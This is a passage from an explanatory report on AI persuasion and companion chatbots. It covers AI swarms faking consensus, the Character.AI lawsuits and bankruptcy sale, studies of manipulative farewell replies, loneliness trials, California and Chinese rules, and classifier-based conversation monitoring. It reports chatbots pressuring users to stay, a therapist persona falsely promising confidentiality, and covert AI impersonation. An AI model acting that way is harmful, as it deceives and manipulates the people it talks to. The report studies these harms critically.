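Accuracy again made little difference to the audience. The share of false claims was almost uncorrelated (0.05) with participants' sense that their partner had lied or made things up. Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that accuracy will depend on the people who build and deploy these systems, since audiences cannot be expected to filter out errors.

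Talking to AI also led participants to give Save the Children about 21 pence more of a £1 bonus than people who had discussed something unrelated. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years increased donations by about 7 pence.

Most of the change in opinions faded. Among participants who answered again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of human persuaders was no longer detectable. Neither the AI nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating. The experiments tested single conversations, and people who talk to a chatbot every day might respond differently.

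### Many accounts, one operator

The Zurich experiment usually placed one AI participant in a discussion, but an influence operation could use dozens. Canvassers in the 2026 study earned £140 an hour and could hold one conversation at a time, whereas an operator can run many AI conversations at once and pays mainly for computing.

*How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025; published in Science in 2026) uses the word "swarm" for a group of AI agents that keep lasting identities and memories and pursue shared goals while varying what they write. The agents adapt to people's reactions, need little supervision and can work across several platforms. Older networks of fake accounts often copied and pasted the same text, which made them easier to find.

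The article's central worry is false consensus. People reasonably give more weight to an opinion when several others reach it separately. Suppose a reader thinks a rumour is as likely to be true as false, and treats each supporting comment as multiplying the odds by 1.5. After five comments the odds are

1.5⁵ ≈ 7.6 to 1

or a probability of about 88%. If one operator wrote all five, they should count as one comment at most, giving a probability of 60%. If the operator would have written them whether or not the rumour was true, they are worth nothing and the reader should stay at 50%.

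Swarms could also influence what people see as normal. In the earlier experiments on shared conventions among people, a committed minority of about 25% could overturn an established choice. Five fake accounts would make up that share of a discussion with 20 participants. But agreeing on a name is much easier than changing a political loyalty, so the threshold for political opinions could be far higher.

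Schroeder and colleagues also describe dangers that do not require persuading anyone, such as harassing journalists until they withdraw from public life, or filling the web with text that later models will learn from. They present these as possible outcomes that depend on how platforms and governments respond. Their article is an argument about risk, and they did not test a swarm on the public.

### Evidence from elections

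Schroeder and colleagues report that AI-made fakes appeared in the 2024 campaigns in Taiwan, India, Indonesia and the US. Two-way conversation is a newer use. Hackenburg and colleagues write that campaigns and covert operations now reportedly use AI to exchange texts with voters, citing press reports, a threat report by Anthropic and a company's case study of a Wisconsin Supreme Court election. They also cite research on people who called on the chatbot Grok during political arguments on X before Portugal's 2025 election.

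These examples show that campaigns and voters use AI, but not that AI has changed an election result. Earlier evidence gives reason to expect small effects. A Russian operation on Twitter in 2016 had no detectable effect on opinions or turnout, and 1% of users saw 70% of its content. Political advertising probably shifts vote choices by less than one percentage point, according to *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary on the 2025 research.

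The main obstacle is getting people to talk to a chatbot. Suppose a campaign contacts a million voters and 2% of them have a long conversation with its chatbot. If the 12.9-point effect translated fully into votes, which is a generous assumption, the campaign would gain about 2,600 votes from conversations just before the election. If the conversations took place several months earlier, only 1.9 points of the effect would remain, and the campaign would gain about 380 votes. Either number could decide a very close race, but neither would matter in most elections.

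A swarm might avoid this obstacle by joining discussions that people already read, but a short comment persuades less than a conversation. In the 2025 experiments, talking with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than reading a 200-word message it had written.

### Two ways of losing trust

Trust in online discussion can fail in two ways. People may believe a fake speaker is real, or suspect a real speaker is fake. Researchers can measure the first error as the share of fake accounts that people accept as real, and the second as the share of real accounts that they doubt.

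Both are needed because a general rise in suspicion reduces one error and increases the other. In an invented example, people doubt 20% of fake accounts and 10% of real ones. After a scandal, they doubt 40% and 24%. A standard measure of how well they can tell the two apart is

d′ = z(share of fakes doubted) − z(share of real accounts doubted)

where z converts each share into a position on a normal curve. The result is 0.44 before the scandal and 0.45 after it. People have caught more fakes only by becoming warier of everyone.

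There is some evidence on the first error. Schroeder and colleagues cite research in which people rated AI-written falsehoods as more human-like than human-written ones. In the 2026 experiments, slowing AI down and shortening its messages raised ratings of its human-likeness by 7.5 points on a 100-point scale but reduced its persuasive effect by 4.2 points. An operator who wants to pass as human in live chat may therefore have to be less persuasive. This trade-off would be weaker on a forum, where people expect long and delayed replies.

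The evidence that people doubt that real speakers are human is mostly anecdotal. After the Zurich experiment, Sara Gilbert of Cornell University asked, "Are people going to trust that they aren't engaging with bots?" In the comments on Retraction Watch's report, one reader described a small gaming community whose members they knew well and felt sure were human. Another replied that Reddit was "basically 95% bots" and advised them to double-check.

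Schroeder and colleagues expect more of this and warn that people will use false accusations to discredit opponents, and that some operators may welcome exposure because it spreads doubt. They do not measure how often it happens. The Zurich team could have surveyed members' trust before and after the announcement, but the draft reports no such survey, so the damage to r/changemyview is unknown.

### Detecting fake accounts

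A detector can also miss fake accounts and flag real ones. Suppose 200 of a forum's 10,000 accounts are fake, and a program catches 90% of the fakes but wrongly flags 3% of the real accounts. It flags 180 fake accounts and 294 real ones, so most of the flagged accounts are real. If the forum automatically suspends every flagged account, it harms members it meant to protect.

Looking for coordination between accounts may work better than judging them one at a time. Schroeder and colleagues recommend that platforms continuously check for groups of accounts that behave suspiciously alike, and let outsiders audit the results. This doesn't require deciding which opinions are true. But real campaigners also coordinate, and swarms can vary their timing and style, so the researchers expect detection to make attacks harder rather than stop them all.

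They also consider asking users to prove that they are human. This would make large numbers of fake accounts more expensive, but verified accounts can be stolen, many people have no identity documents, and dissidents may need anonymity. The article therefore suggests ways of verifying people without publishing their names. On a forum like r/changemyview, such a check would show that a person owned an account but not that they wrote its comments.

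### The EU's disclosure duty

Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Act has required providers of interactive AI systems to design them so that people know they are dealing with AI. Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) confirmed that the duty had taken effect. A separate law delayed the Act's rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring, by more than a year, but not this duty, according to Net Influencer's *The EU AI Act and the Creator Economy* (2026).

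Providers must also add machine-readable marks to AI-generated content. According to the European Commission's *Commission publishes guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers* (2026), providers whose systems were already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to comply. These marks help software identify AI content, but they do not satisfy the duty to inform people because readers cannot see them.

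The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explicitly cover AI bots on social networks. An agent should disclose that it is an AI and on whose behalf it acts wherever it is reasonably likely to interact with people. It must also disclose this when asked, which matters for companion chatbots that claim to be human. Free and open-source systems must also comply. The maximum fine is €15 million or, for companies, 3% of worldwide annual turnover if that is higher, with lower limits for small businesses. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the law means.

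The duty would probably not have stopped the Zurich experiment, even if it had applied at the time. The Act exempts systems that researchers develop and use solely for scientific research. One example from the Commission is a study of whether people can tell a talking AI from a human, which would not have to disclose the AI. Research ethics and data protection law still apply, so the main protection for people in such experiments remains the ethics committee, whose advice in Zurich was not binding.

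The guidelines also exempt AI-written replies that a person has properly reviewed and sent as the main participant in the conversation. This makes sense for an employee who uses AI to draft an email, but an influence operation could hire people to approve AI comments and post them under invented names. The Commission warns companies not to avoid the duty by citing the mere possibility of human review. However, outsiders will rarely be able to tell how carefully someone read a comment before posting it.

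The rule should work best for companies that sell chatbots openly, because regulators can find and fine them. It will do much less to restrain anonymous operators who alter the software, as with OpenClaw.

### Whether disclosure reduces persuasion

Labelling an argument as AI-generated probably does little to make it less persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which such labels did not reduce the effect of messages, and Cheng and colleagues found something similar for flattering advice. A label might even make some arguments more persuasive. Walsh (2025), in *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?*, reports on Stanford research suggesting that people may find some arguments more credible when AI delivers them.

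These findings may not apply to the Zurich accounts, because a label would also have revealed that their personal stories were invented. A comment that begins "as a Black man" loses its authority if the reader knows that a machine wrote it. Researchers could test this with consenting participants by randomly varying whether a comment is labeled as AI-written and whether it includes a personal story. If labels reduce persuasion only when the AI claims a human experience, they would be useful against impersonation but not against large numbers of doubtful factual claims.

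Disclosure has other uses even if it doesn't change how persuasive an AI agent is. It lets people decide whether to debate with a machine and lets a forum enforce its rules. If each account also names its operator, as the Commission says agents should, readers can see that 50 supportive comments come from one source and count them as one opinion.

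## Character.AI: companion chatbots, teenagers and the laws that followed

Character.AI is an app for conversations with AI characters, most of them created by its users. Unlike the Zurich researchers' subjects, its users generally know they are talking to an AI, but many become attached to it anyway. Several families have blamed the app for a child's suicide or self-harm. The company filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, and as of 5 December a court had not yet approved the sale of the app and its users' conversations.

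### A platform of user-made characters

Former Google researchers founded Character.AI in 2021 (Giella, 2026, *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*). Anyone can invent a character, such as a film hero, a therapist or a jealous boyfriend, describe its personality and publish it for others to use. The description serves as standing instructions for the company's language model.

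Users in effect design new agents and release them to the public on the same day, which makes the product hard to evaluate before release. Tests of the underlying model reveal little about how a particular character, such as a jealous boyfriend, will behave, and the company could hardly test millions of characters one by one.

The app is also built for long relationships. According to TechSpot's *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats* (2026), people talk with characters for weeks or months, and the company stores every exchange. KQED's *Your Chatbot Just Went Bankrupt. What Happens Now to Your User Data?* (2026) cites company legal filings that put monthly users at roughly 12 million, at least 2 million of them children, and time on the platform at about two hours a day. OpenAI, by comparison, puts teenagers' average use of ChatGPT at under 15 minutes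 a day.

### The deaths and the lawsuits

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024. He had been in a sexual and romantic relationship with a Character.AI chatbot, and *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) describes his breakdown as closely tied to that relationship. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company that October. She alleged that it had knowingly offered children a dangerous product and that its chatbots had presented themselves to her son as a real person, a therapist and a lover. Families in other states then brought similar cases.

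The company expressed condolences and announced new safety features. In court it argued that the US constitution protects its chatbots' output as free speech. In May 2025 a federal judge allowed most of Garcia's claims to proceed and declined, at that stage, to treat the output as protected speech. A judge deciding whether a case can proceed assumes that the plaintiff's factual claims are true, so the ruling did not establish that the company had caused the death.

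Character.AI settled several of the lawsuits before trial in early 2026, so no court decided in those cases whether the chatbots had caused the harm. Its chief executive, Colin Adams, later told the bankruptcy court that 46 states and territories were investigating the company.

Outside tests provide firmer evidence about how the chatbots behave, though not about why any child died. Stanford Medicine (2025) reports that researchers posing as teenagers on Character.AI, Nomi and Replika easily drew the chatbots into inappropriate talk about sex, self-harm, violence and drugs. The researchers were trying to elicit such talk, so their results cannot show how often ordinary teenagers encountered it.

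### Safeguards added after release

Character.AI added most of its known protections after the product had reached children. In October 2024 it announced pop-ups that would direct users to a crisis line when they mentioned suicide or self-harm, a notice after an hour of use, and a more prominent reminder that characters are not real people. In December 2024 it described a separate, more cautious model for teenagers. It later offered parents a weekly email showing how long their child had spent on the app and which characters the child talked to most.

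Each of these measures left a gap. A crisis pop-up appears only if the system recognises what the user means. The parents' email showed how long a child had talked to a character but not what either had written. A separate model for teenagers protects only those whose age the company knows, and a 14-year-old can type in a false date of birth.

The company went much further in November 2025, when it stopped users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with characters. These users could still use other features, such as making videos and stories. The rollback came about three years after the public launch. Giella reports that the company called this and related measures "extraordinary steps" and more conservative than those of its peers. In 2026 the company announced more help for users who mention self-harm, stronger oversight of conversations, and a way for users to block each other.

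An age limit is blunt, but it doesn't require anyone to decide which of a million characters are dangerous. It still depends on identifying children, and it leaves the product unchanged for a lonely 19-year-old.

### How a companion can manipulate without being told to

A companion chatbot can manipulate people without being instructed to. Suppose a developer tests two versions of a character. When a user says "I have to go", one replies "Take care" and the other replies "Already?" If the developer keeps whichever version holds users longer, it will probably be the second, even if nobody at the company intended to make people feel guilty. Companion apps earn money from subscriptions, advertising and purchases, so their developers have a reason to measure how long users stay. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) links misaligned training goals more generally to deception and reduced autonomy,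 but it offers these links as hypotheses for others to test.

A model playing a devoted girlfriend may also plead simply because it fits the part, since language models are trained on many stories in which lovers plead and friends take offence. According to the Harvard Digital Data Design Institute, this affects users because they can begin to feel responsible for a companion that acts as though it has feelings, and feel pressure to look after it.

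Some personas also make false claims about themselves. When two consumer groups tested a Character.AI chatbot that posed as a therapist, it told them, "Anything you share here stays just between you and me". *Character.AI's December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids' Data* (Jones, 2026) takes the quotation from a court filing by the states. The claim was false because the company was storing the conversations. The model may just have been playing its role convincingly, since a real therapist would say something similar, but a user who believed it might reveal much more.

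Memory can make these appeals stronger. A character that remembers a user's divorce can bring it up when the user tries to leave, which may keep them chatting longer than a generic reply would. The same use of earlier conversations that makes the character seem attentive can have this effect, even if the model has no plan to exploit the divorce.

### What companions do when users say goodbye

*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examined how six popular apps respond when a user tries to leave. GPT-4o played the user, exchanging four messages with a companion and then sending a farewell such as "I think I'll log off now". The researchers collected 200 replies from each app, and two of them independently judged whether each reply was manipulative.

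| App | Manipulative replies |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59.0% |
| Talkie | 57.0% |
| Replika | 31.0% |
| Character.AI | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

The average for the first five was 37.4%. About a third of the manipulative replies suggested that the user was leaving too soon, which was the most common tactic. Others implied that the companion would suffer, demanded an answer, hinted at something the user would miss, or described physically holding the user back. A few carried on as if the user had not said goodbye.

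The Character.AI figure is based on 200 replies, so its margin of error is about six percentage points either way. The researchers chose popular characters at random, so the figure describes what a new user might encounter. It could be higher or lower for someone who has talked to a character for months. The researchers also cannot tell whether the company, the character's creator or the model's training was responsible for a given reply. Flourish, a wellness app run as a public benefit corporation, shows that a companion can let users leave without pressing them to stay, but it offers only one supportive character and none written to act like a jealous boyfriend.

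The paper's pre-study examined conversations from Flourish, from an older chatbot called Cleverbot and from an earlier experiment. People said an explicit goodbye in 12% to 23% of the conversations, but in more than half of the longest ones, so the most engaged users are the most likely to receive these replies.

De Freitas and colleagues then tested whether the tactics work. In one experiment, 1,161 US adults talked to a chatbot for 15 minutes, sent a goodbye message, and received one of six replies. They could then leave or stay for up to ten more minutes.

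| Reply to the farewell | Average extra time (seconds) | Average extra messages |
|---|---|---|
| An ordinary goodbye | 16 | 0.2 |
| A hint at something more to say | 98 | 3.6 |
| Physical restraint | 63 | 1.6 |
| Pressure to answer | 55 | 1.5 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 43 | 1.0 |
| "I exist solely for you" | 42 | 0.9 |

The paper reports an increase of up to 14 times. The multiple is this large because people who get an ordinary goodbye hardly stay at all. Even the most effective reply kept people for only about a minute and a half, though it did so against their stated wish. The researchers read 250 of the conversations in which people wrote back, and in about three quarters of them the person repeated that they wanted to leave. Many stayed out of politeness, and one offered to come back after eight in the evening.

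Curiosity explained the extra time when the chatbot hinted at a secret, and anger explained some of the extra messages. Enjoyment did not explain the extra time, so a company that treats longer sessions as a sign of satisfaction could be counting people who are annoyed and trying to leave.

The tactics also hurt the company. In a final experiment, people exposed to them felt more manipulated, more inclined to stop using the app and more likely to criticise it to others. An A/B test lasting a few days would record the extra time people spend on the app but probably miss the customers who leave a month later. OpenAI's trial in April 2025 similarly measured approval without detecting the harm.

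### Do companions make people more or less lonely?

Findings on loneliness are mixed and depend a good deal on how a study measures it. De Freitas and colleagues cite their earlier experiments, in which talking to an AI companion eased loneliness, mainly because people felt heard. In one, people talked to a companion for 15 minutes a day for a week. Relief after a conversation is a real benefit, but a week is too short to show whether people later see their friends less.

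*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) summarises a longer, 21-day trial in which researchers assigned 183 people either to chat daily with a companion or to play word games. The paper reports no overall difference between the two groups in loneliness or human relationships. A month later, the word games were more habit-forming than the companion, which is a reason not to assume that companions are addictive for everyone.

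In the largest trial, researchers from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*). They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an expressive voice, and to personal, impersonal or freely chosen topics.

Overall, loneliness fell slightly over the four weeks, but people also socialised less. Everyone used a chatbot, so there was no comparison group without one, and holidays or the time of year could have caused both changes. People assigned personal topics ended up slightly lonelier than those who chose their own topics, but also less emotionally dependent on the chatbot. The voices seemed to help at first, but this advantage faded among people who used them heavily.

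People who spent more time with ChatGPT were lonelier at the end, socialised less and depended on it more, and this finding attracted the most attention. However, participants chose how much to use it, and their daily average ranged from 1 minute to almost 28. The trial's evidence on heavy use is therefore only observational, although it did test voices and topics experimentally.

#### Why heavy use is hard to interpret

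Loneliness may lead people to use chatbots more. In an invented example on Fang and colleagues' loneliness scale, which runs from 1 to 4, Ana starts at 3.0, talks to a chatbot for 25 minutes a day and falls to 2.8. Ben starts at 1.8, barely uses the chatbot and stays at 1.8. Ana, the heavier user, is still lonelier than Ben, although the chatbot helped her.

Fang and colleagues adjusted for how lonely people were at the start, which deals with this problem but not with changes during the study. Suppose Cara and Dev both start with a loneliness score of 2.0, and Cara's partner leaves her in the second week. She becomes lonelier and turns to the chatbot for comfort. Because their starting scores were identical, the adjustment makes no difference, and the analysis may attribute the effects of the breakup to the chatbot.

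Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) describes a survey of 1,131 Character.AI users. Intense use was associated with lower well-being among people with small social networks, especially those who had come for companionship. The researchers warn of a vicious circle in which isolated people turn to a companion, see others less and become more isolated. The results fit this explanation, but because the survey was taken at one point in time, they could also have a simpler one, that unhappy, isolated people use the app more.

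People's accounts of why they use the app are also unreliable. Just under 12% said companionship was their main reason, but about half described their chatbot as something like a friend or partner. In the transcripts that 244 of them donated, more than 80% of sessions focused on emotional and social support.

#### Following users for a year

*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users, and 439 of them again about 12 months later. People who had used chatbots intensively tended to keep doing so, and this continued use was associated with lower well-being. Time spent with other people in person accounted for much of the association.

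The effect was small. Use that was one standard deviation more intense was associated with 0.17 standard deviations less time with others, and each standard deviation less time with others was associated with well-being about 0.14 standard deviations lower. Multiplying the two gives a fall in well-being of about 0.02 standard deviations through reduced time with others. The researchers measured later use, social contact and later well-being in the same follow-up survey, so they cannot tell which changed first. For example, someone who becomes depressed may see fewer friends and talk to a chatbot more. Nearly two thirds of the original group did not take part in the follow-up, and they may have fared differently from those who did.

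#### Taking the chatbot away

An experiment can avoid much of this difficulty by taking AI away from people who already use it. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, randomly assigned 625 ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for two weeks or one day, and enforced this by blocking more than 30 services. Compared with the one-day group, the two-week group became less lonely, by 0.10 standard deviations, and met more people in person. Some of its members said they had asked friends or colleagues questions they would otherwise have asked AI.

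The difference in loneliness persisted two weeks after the experiment, at 0.16 standard deviations, though only 442 people answered the follow-up survey. General well-being did not change significantly. Participants knew which group they were in, and people who have just given something up for two weeks may expect to feel better.

This experiment is better evidence of cause than the surveys, but about 84% of its participants used ChatGPT mainly for productivity rather than companionship. Losing a companion chatbot might help someone who has been avoiding friends, but it might badly hurt someone who has none. The most useful next step would be to repeat the experiment with willing adult users of companion apps and follow them for several months. The effects on teenagers would still be unknown, because these experiments tested adults.

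*AI Companions* (Linthicum, 2026), a review written with researchers from Stanford and Carnegie Mellon, concludes that the net effect of AI companions on individuals and society is still an open question. The possible benefits it lists include reduced loneliness, practice at social skills and support for people with few other options. The risks include dependency, isolation and manipulation. Anthropic co-organised the workshop behind the review, and OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI took part. Several of the review's authors also ran the surveys of Character.AI users and the experiment on giving up ChatGPT, so its conclusions are not fully independent of those studies.

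### California's SB 243

California's SB 243, one of the first US laws on companion chatbots, passed the legislature in 2025 and took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers systems that give humanlike responses and can meet a user's social needs over repeated conversations. It excludes customer-service bots, as well as most video game characters and voice assistants.

| Duty | Whom it protects | Stage |
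|---|---|---|
| State clearly that the chatbot is AI if a reasonable person could mistake it for a human | All users | Design |
| Maintain and publish a protocol against suicide and self-harm content, including referral to crisis services | All users | Design and monitoring |
| Remind users at least every three hours to take a break and that the chatbot is not human | Known minors | Design |
| Take reasonable measures against sexually explicit images and suggestions | Known minors | Design and monitoring |
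| Warn that companion chatbots may not suit some minors | Minors and parents | Rollout |
| Report crisis referrals and protocols to the state every year, from 1 July 2027 | The public | Monitoring |

People harmed by a violation can sue for damages of at least $1,000 per violation, so the law has some force even if the state is slow to act.

None of these duties requires a company to test a companion before releasing it. The law also does little to restrict the farewell tactics, so a companion can remind a teenager that it is AI, suggest a break, and then plead with them to stay. An earlier version of the bill would have required outside audits and reasonable steps against features that encourage more use, such as unpredictable rewards, but legislators removed both requirements.

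The special duties towards children apply when the operator knows that a user is a minor, so a company that avoids checking ages could have fewer duties than one that checks carefully. The reminder every three hours would also miss most of the heavy use on Character.AI, where use averaged about two hours a day, probably split across several sessions.

### China's rules on human-like services

China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, published draft measures on "human-like interactive services" in December 2025 and took comments until 25 January 2026. The draft covers services that imitate a human personality and interact emotionally with the public. The table lists its main duties, which may differ in the final measures.

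| Duty in the draft | Stage |
|---|---|
| Do not aim to replace social contact, control users' psychology or make them dependent | Design |
| Let users leave easily, and stop when they ask to leave | Design |
| Carry out a security assessment at launch, and again when the service grows large | Evaluation and rollout |
| Get a guardian's consent before offering emotional companionship to a minor | Rollout |
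| Tell users that they are talking to AI, and remind them to pause after two hours of continuous use | Design and monitoring |
| Watch for extreme distress and dependence, and have a person take over if a user threatens suicide | Monitoring |
| Do not give conversations to third parties without consent or a legal basis, and let users delete them | Monitoring and closure |
| Give notice before withdrawing a service | Closure |

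The draft deals much more directly with manipulation than California's SB 243. Its rule on leaving would prohibit many of the replies that De Freitas and colleagues found. It also covers evaluation, which SB 243 omits, and would require providers to plan for the end of a service.

The draft would also require far more surveillance. A provider would have to analyse the emotions of all its users to detect dependence, and collect guardians' contact details to call them in an emergency. Classifiers make mistakes about distress, a problem OpenAI and Anthropic also face when they monitor conversations. The draft's bans also cover content that endangers national security or spreads rumours, so the same monitoring could help the government censor private conversations. A country could adopt the draft's rule on leaving without the rest.

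### What happens to the conversations

Character.AI's bankruptcy made the closure of a companion service a practical problem. The company sought to sell or license nearly everything it owned, according to the notice approved by the Delaware court and reproduced on its blog in *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). KQED reports that Adams attributed the filing to high legal costs, the struggle to become profitable, and investors' concern about lawsuits.

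Disney offered $20 million to license some of the technology, but not the app or users' conversations, which were the subject of the dispute. A company called Smirks and Pangs, formed one day before Character.AI selected its bid, offered $10 million in cash for both. Hong (2026), in *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday*, reports that the conversations came from more than 21 million US accounts, of which 2.1 million belonged to registered minors. Character.AI tried to keep the buyer's backer confidential, arguing that disclosure would reveal its investment strategy. The judge made disclosure a condition of the opening bid, and the backer was Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm.

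The material for sale also included location-related data and the internal risk scores the company had given flagged users. The safety system had apparently produced some of the most sensitive information about these users, and that information still existed after the company could no longer pay for the system.

The attorneys general of 41 states and the District of Columbia objected that state law bars the sale of users' personal information, particularly sensitive chats and those written by minors, and that Character.AI had promised not to sell it. Oregon complained that the buyer would not have to honour requests to delete data (Duncan, 2026, *AG Rayfield Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character AI Users' Private Chats*). The states had asked for protections earlier, but a draft contract left out all nine of their conditions (Rijo, 2026, *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's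 user data conditions*). The later agreement with Smirks and Pangs depended on a court order allowing the chats to be moved without further consent, and the company's privacy promises would end when the sale closed (Rijo, 2026, *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent*).

Under US law, bankruptcy does not release a company from all its privacy obligations, although a lawyer at the Electronic Privacy Information Center, quoted in EPIC's *AI Weekly*, compared it to a way to "get out of all your privacy obligations free of charge". If a company's privacy policy forbids the transfer of personal data, a bankruptcy court can approve a sale that breaks the policy only after an independent privacy ombudsman is appointed, and not if someone shows that the sale would violate other laws. The states' objections matter because they claim such violations.

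#### The result of the auction

Smirks and Pangs won the auction with a bid worth more than $32 million, the company announced in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). The cash part is $24.7 million, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). That equals about three months of losses for Character.AI, which had been losing $8 million to $9 million a month, a rate that helps to explain the hurry. Disney won its licence for $20 million. The court has scheduled a hearing on both deals for 7 and 8 December, and the company hopes to complete them around 31 December.

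Character.AI denies that the deal is a sale of data. It says the buyer will keep the app running, and that user information has to move with it so that people keep their characters and chat histories. It also says that no accounts or data of users under 18 will transfer, and that the buyer is committed to its safety and privacy standards.

Excluding minors' accounts is a real concession to the states, but it leaves gaps. Some children will have registered as adults, and other users have turned 18 since they wrote their most private messages. The states specifically objected to selling chats that users had created as minors. The announcement does not explain what will happen to the excluded data. The commitment to high standards will protect users only if someone can enforce it, and the judge could make that possible by writing specific duties into the sale order.

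Jones wants the court to pause the sale until it knows how the company built its models, since the company may have used data it had no right to collect. The concern is reasonable because removing a child's account does not remove what a model learned from the child's messages. But a long delay could destroy the business, and adult users would then lose companions they value. Asking each adult whether to transfer or delete their history would respect both groups, although it would take time and reduce what the buyer gets.

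### A duty of care or broad restrictions

A duty of care would require companies to take reasonable steps against harm they can foresee. The argument for applying this duty to companion chatbots is that the company chooses what to optimise and can see patterns across millions of conversations, while a user sees only their own. A teenager would find it hard to notice that a character's displays of sadness at every goodbye help to sell subscriptions. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer advocacy group, goes further and calls replacing human relationships with AI companions a high-risk use, especially for young people.

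A duty of care can also cover design and evaluation, which lists of warnings and pop-ups mostly miss. A company might have to test how its characters respond when users say goodbye, or simulate a long relationship before release. Lindahl (2026) explains in *CMU Researchers Study Risks of AI Companionship* that researchers at Carnegie Mellon University are developing such simulations because attachment can grow gradually and its early signs are hard to spot. They are also studying court documents, since few outsiders can see real conversations. It is unclear how well a simulated user can imitate months of growing attachment.

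The weakness of a duty of care is that it is vague. Companies may not know what counts as reasonable until a court decides, usually after someone has been hurt, and a cautious company might end any conversation about sadness to protect itself. Specific minimum duties would help. For example, the law could say that a companion chatbot must not pressure users to stay when they say goodbye, and must not claim to be human when someone sincerely asks.

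Broad restrictions need stronger evidence because they also take away the chatbots' benefits. The Virginia Division of Legislative Services' *2026 AI Chatbots Report* (2026) identifies sycophancy, humanlike design and the prolonging of conversations as risky, but finds little evidence so far that such features cause harm across the population. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, made a related argument in October 2025 when he vetoed AB 1064, a bill that would have kept many companion chatbots away from minors, saying it could unintentionally lead to a total ban on minors using them.

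Restrictions can also push users to other chatbots. Linthicum and her co-authors describe companionship as "a mode of use, not only a product category", so a teenager shut out of Character.AI may confide in a general assistant or a smaller app with fewer safeguards. Age checks also create risks, because users have to hand over identity documents or face scans repeatedly if every app runs its own check. The review prefers a single check on the device, but acknowledges that no trusted system for this exists at scale.

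The case for limits is much stronger for children than for adults. Uncertainty about harm is a poor reason to expose a 13-year-old to sexual role-play, and a child loses little by waiting. Participants in the workshop behind the review could not agree on how much intimacy or erotic role-play companies should allow for adults. The most defensible rules for adults restrict conduct that works against their stated wishes, such as a chatbot pleading with someone who is trying to leave. An abrupt ban could also do harm. When Replika removed erotic role-play, users reported reactions that resembled grief. A regulator that orders a companion off the market should therefore give people notice and let them keep or delete their conversations.

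## Monitoring live conversations at OpenAI and Anthropic

Laws on companion chatbots increasingly call on companies to notice when a user is in danger, which they can do only by examining private conversations. OpenAI and Anthropic already do this on a large scale, using AI models to sort conversations by written criteria. Both have published estimates of how often signs of harm appear. These estimates cover far more people than the experiments on sycophancy or companionship, but each company wrote its own definitions, and the classifiers make mistakes.

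### Sorting conversations that nobody reads

No team could read millions of chats, and few users would want one to. Anthropic uses a tool called Anthropic Insights, formerly Clio. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used it to look for conversations that might weaken people's judgement or autonomy. Their method had four steps:

1. They sampled 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025.
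2. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, discarded conversations with nothing relevant in them, such as purely technical work.
3. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe for each kind of harm, following written criteria.
4. The stronger model also described what happened in each conversation. Software grouped similar descriptions, and a model summarised each group.

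The researchers saw counts and summaries instead of the conversations, and the tool drops any group with too few people in it.

Sharma and colleagues checked the ratings against human labels on a separate set of conversations, and more than 95% were within one level of the human rating. This standard is lenient because it counts a rating of "severe" as a match even when a person rated the conversation "moderate". Before the rating began, the small model filtered the conversations and kept almost 90% of those with moderate or severe signs.

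OpenAI sorts conversations using detailed guides that describe warning signs and good and bad replies. It reviews these guides with outside clinicians. *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives the resulting estimates, but not the sample size or the classifiers' error rates, which matter a great deal when the harm is rare.

### Why most flags can be wrong

Suppose a company checks a million chats, of which 1,000 are harmful. Its classifier catches 90% of the harmful chats and wrongly flags 1% of the others.

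| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 900 | 9,990 | 10,890 |
| Not flagged | 100 | 989,010 | 989,110 |

Only 900 of the 10,890 flags, or about 8%, are correct. As with the detector of fake forum accounts, this is because harmless cases far outnumber harmful ones.

If a reviewer needs three minutes for each flag, checking them all would take about 545 hours, and reviewers would spend most of that time reading the private conversations of people who were in no danger. They would still not see the 100 harmful chats that the classifier missed. After a dozen false alarms in a row, a tired reviewer might also dismiss a correct flag.

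A stricter threshold gives reviewers fewer false flags but misses more harmful chats. If the classifier caught only half of the harmful chats and wrongly flagged 1 in 10,000 of the others, it would produce about 600 flags, 83% of them correct, and miss 500 harmful chats. A second classifier can also remove false flags, though less well if it makes the same mistakes as the first.

Classifier errors also distort estimates of how common a harm is. In the first example, 1.089% of chats were flagged but only 0.1% were harmful. A company that knows its error rates can correct for this with

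true rate = (f − b) / (a − b)

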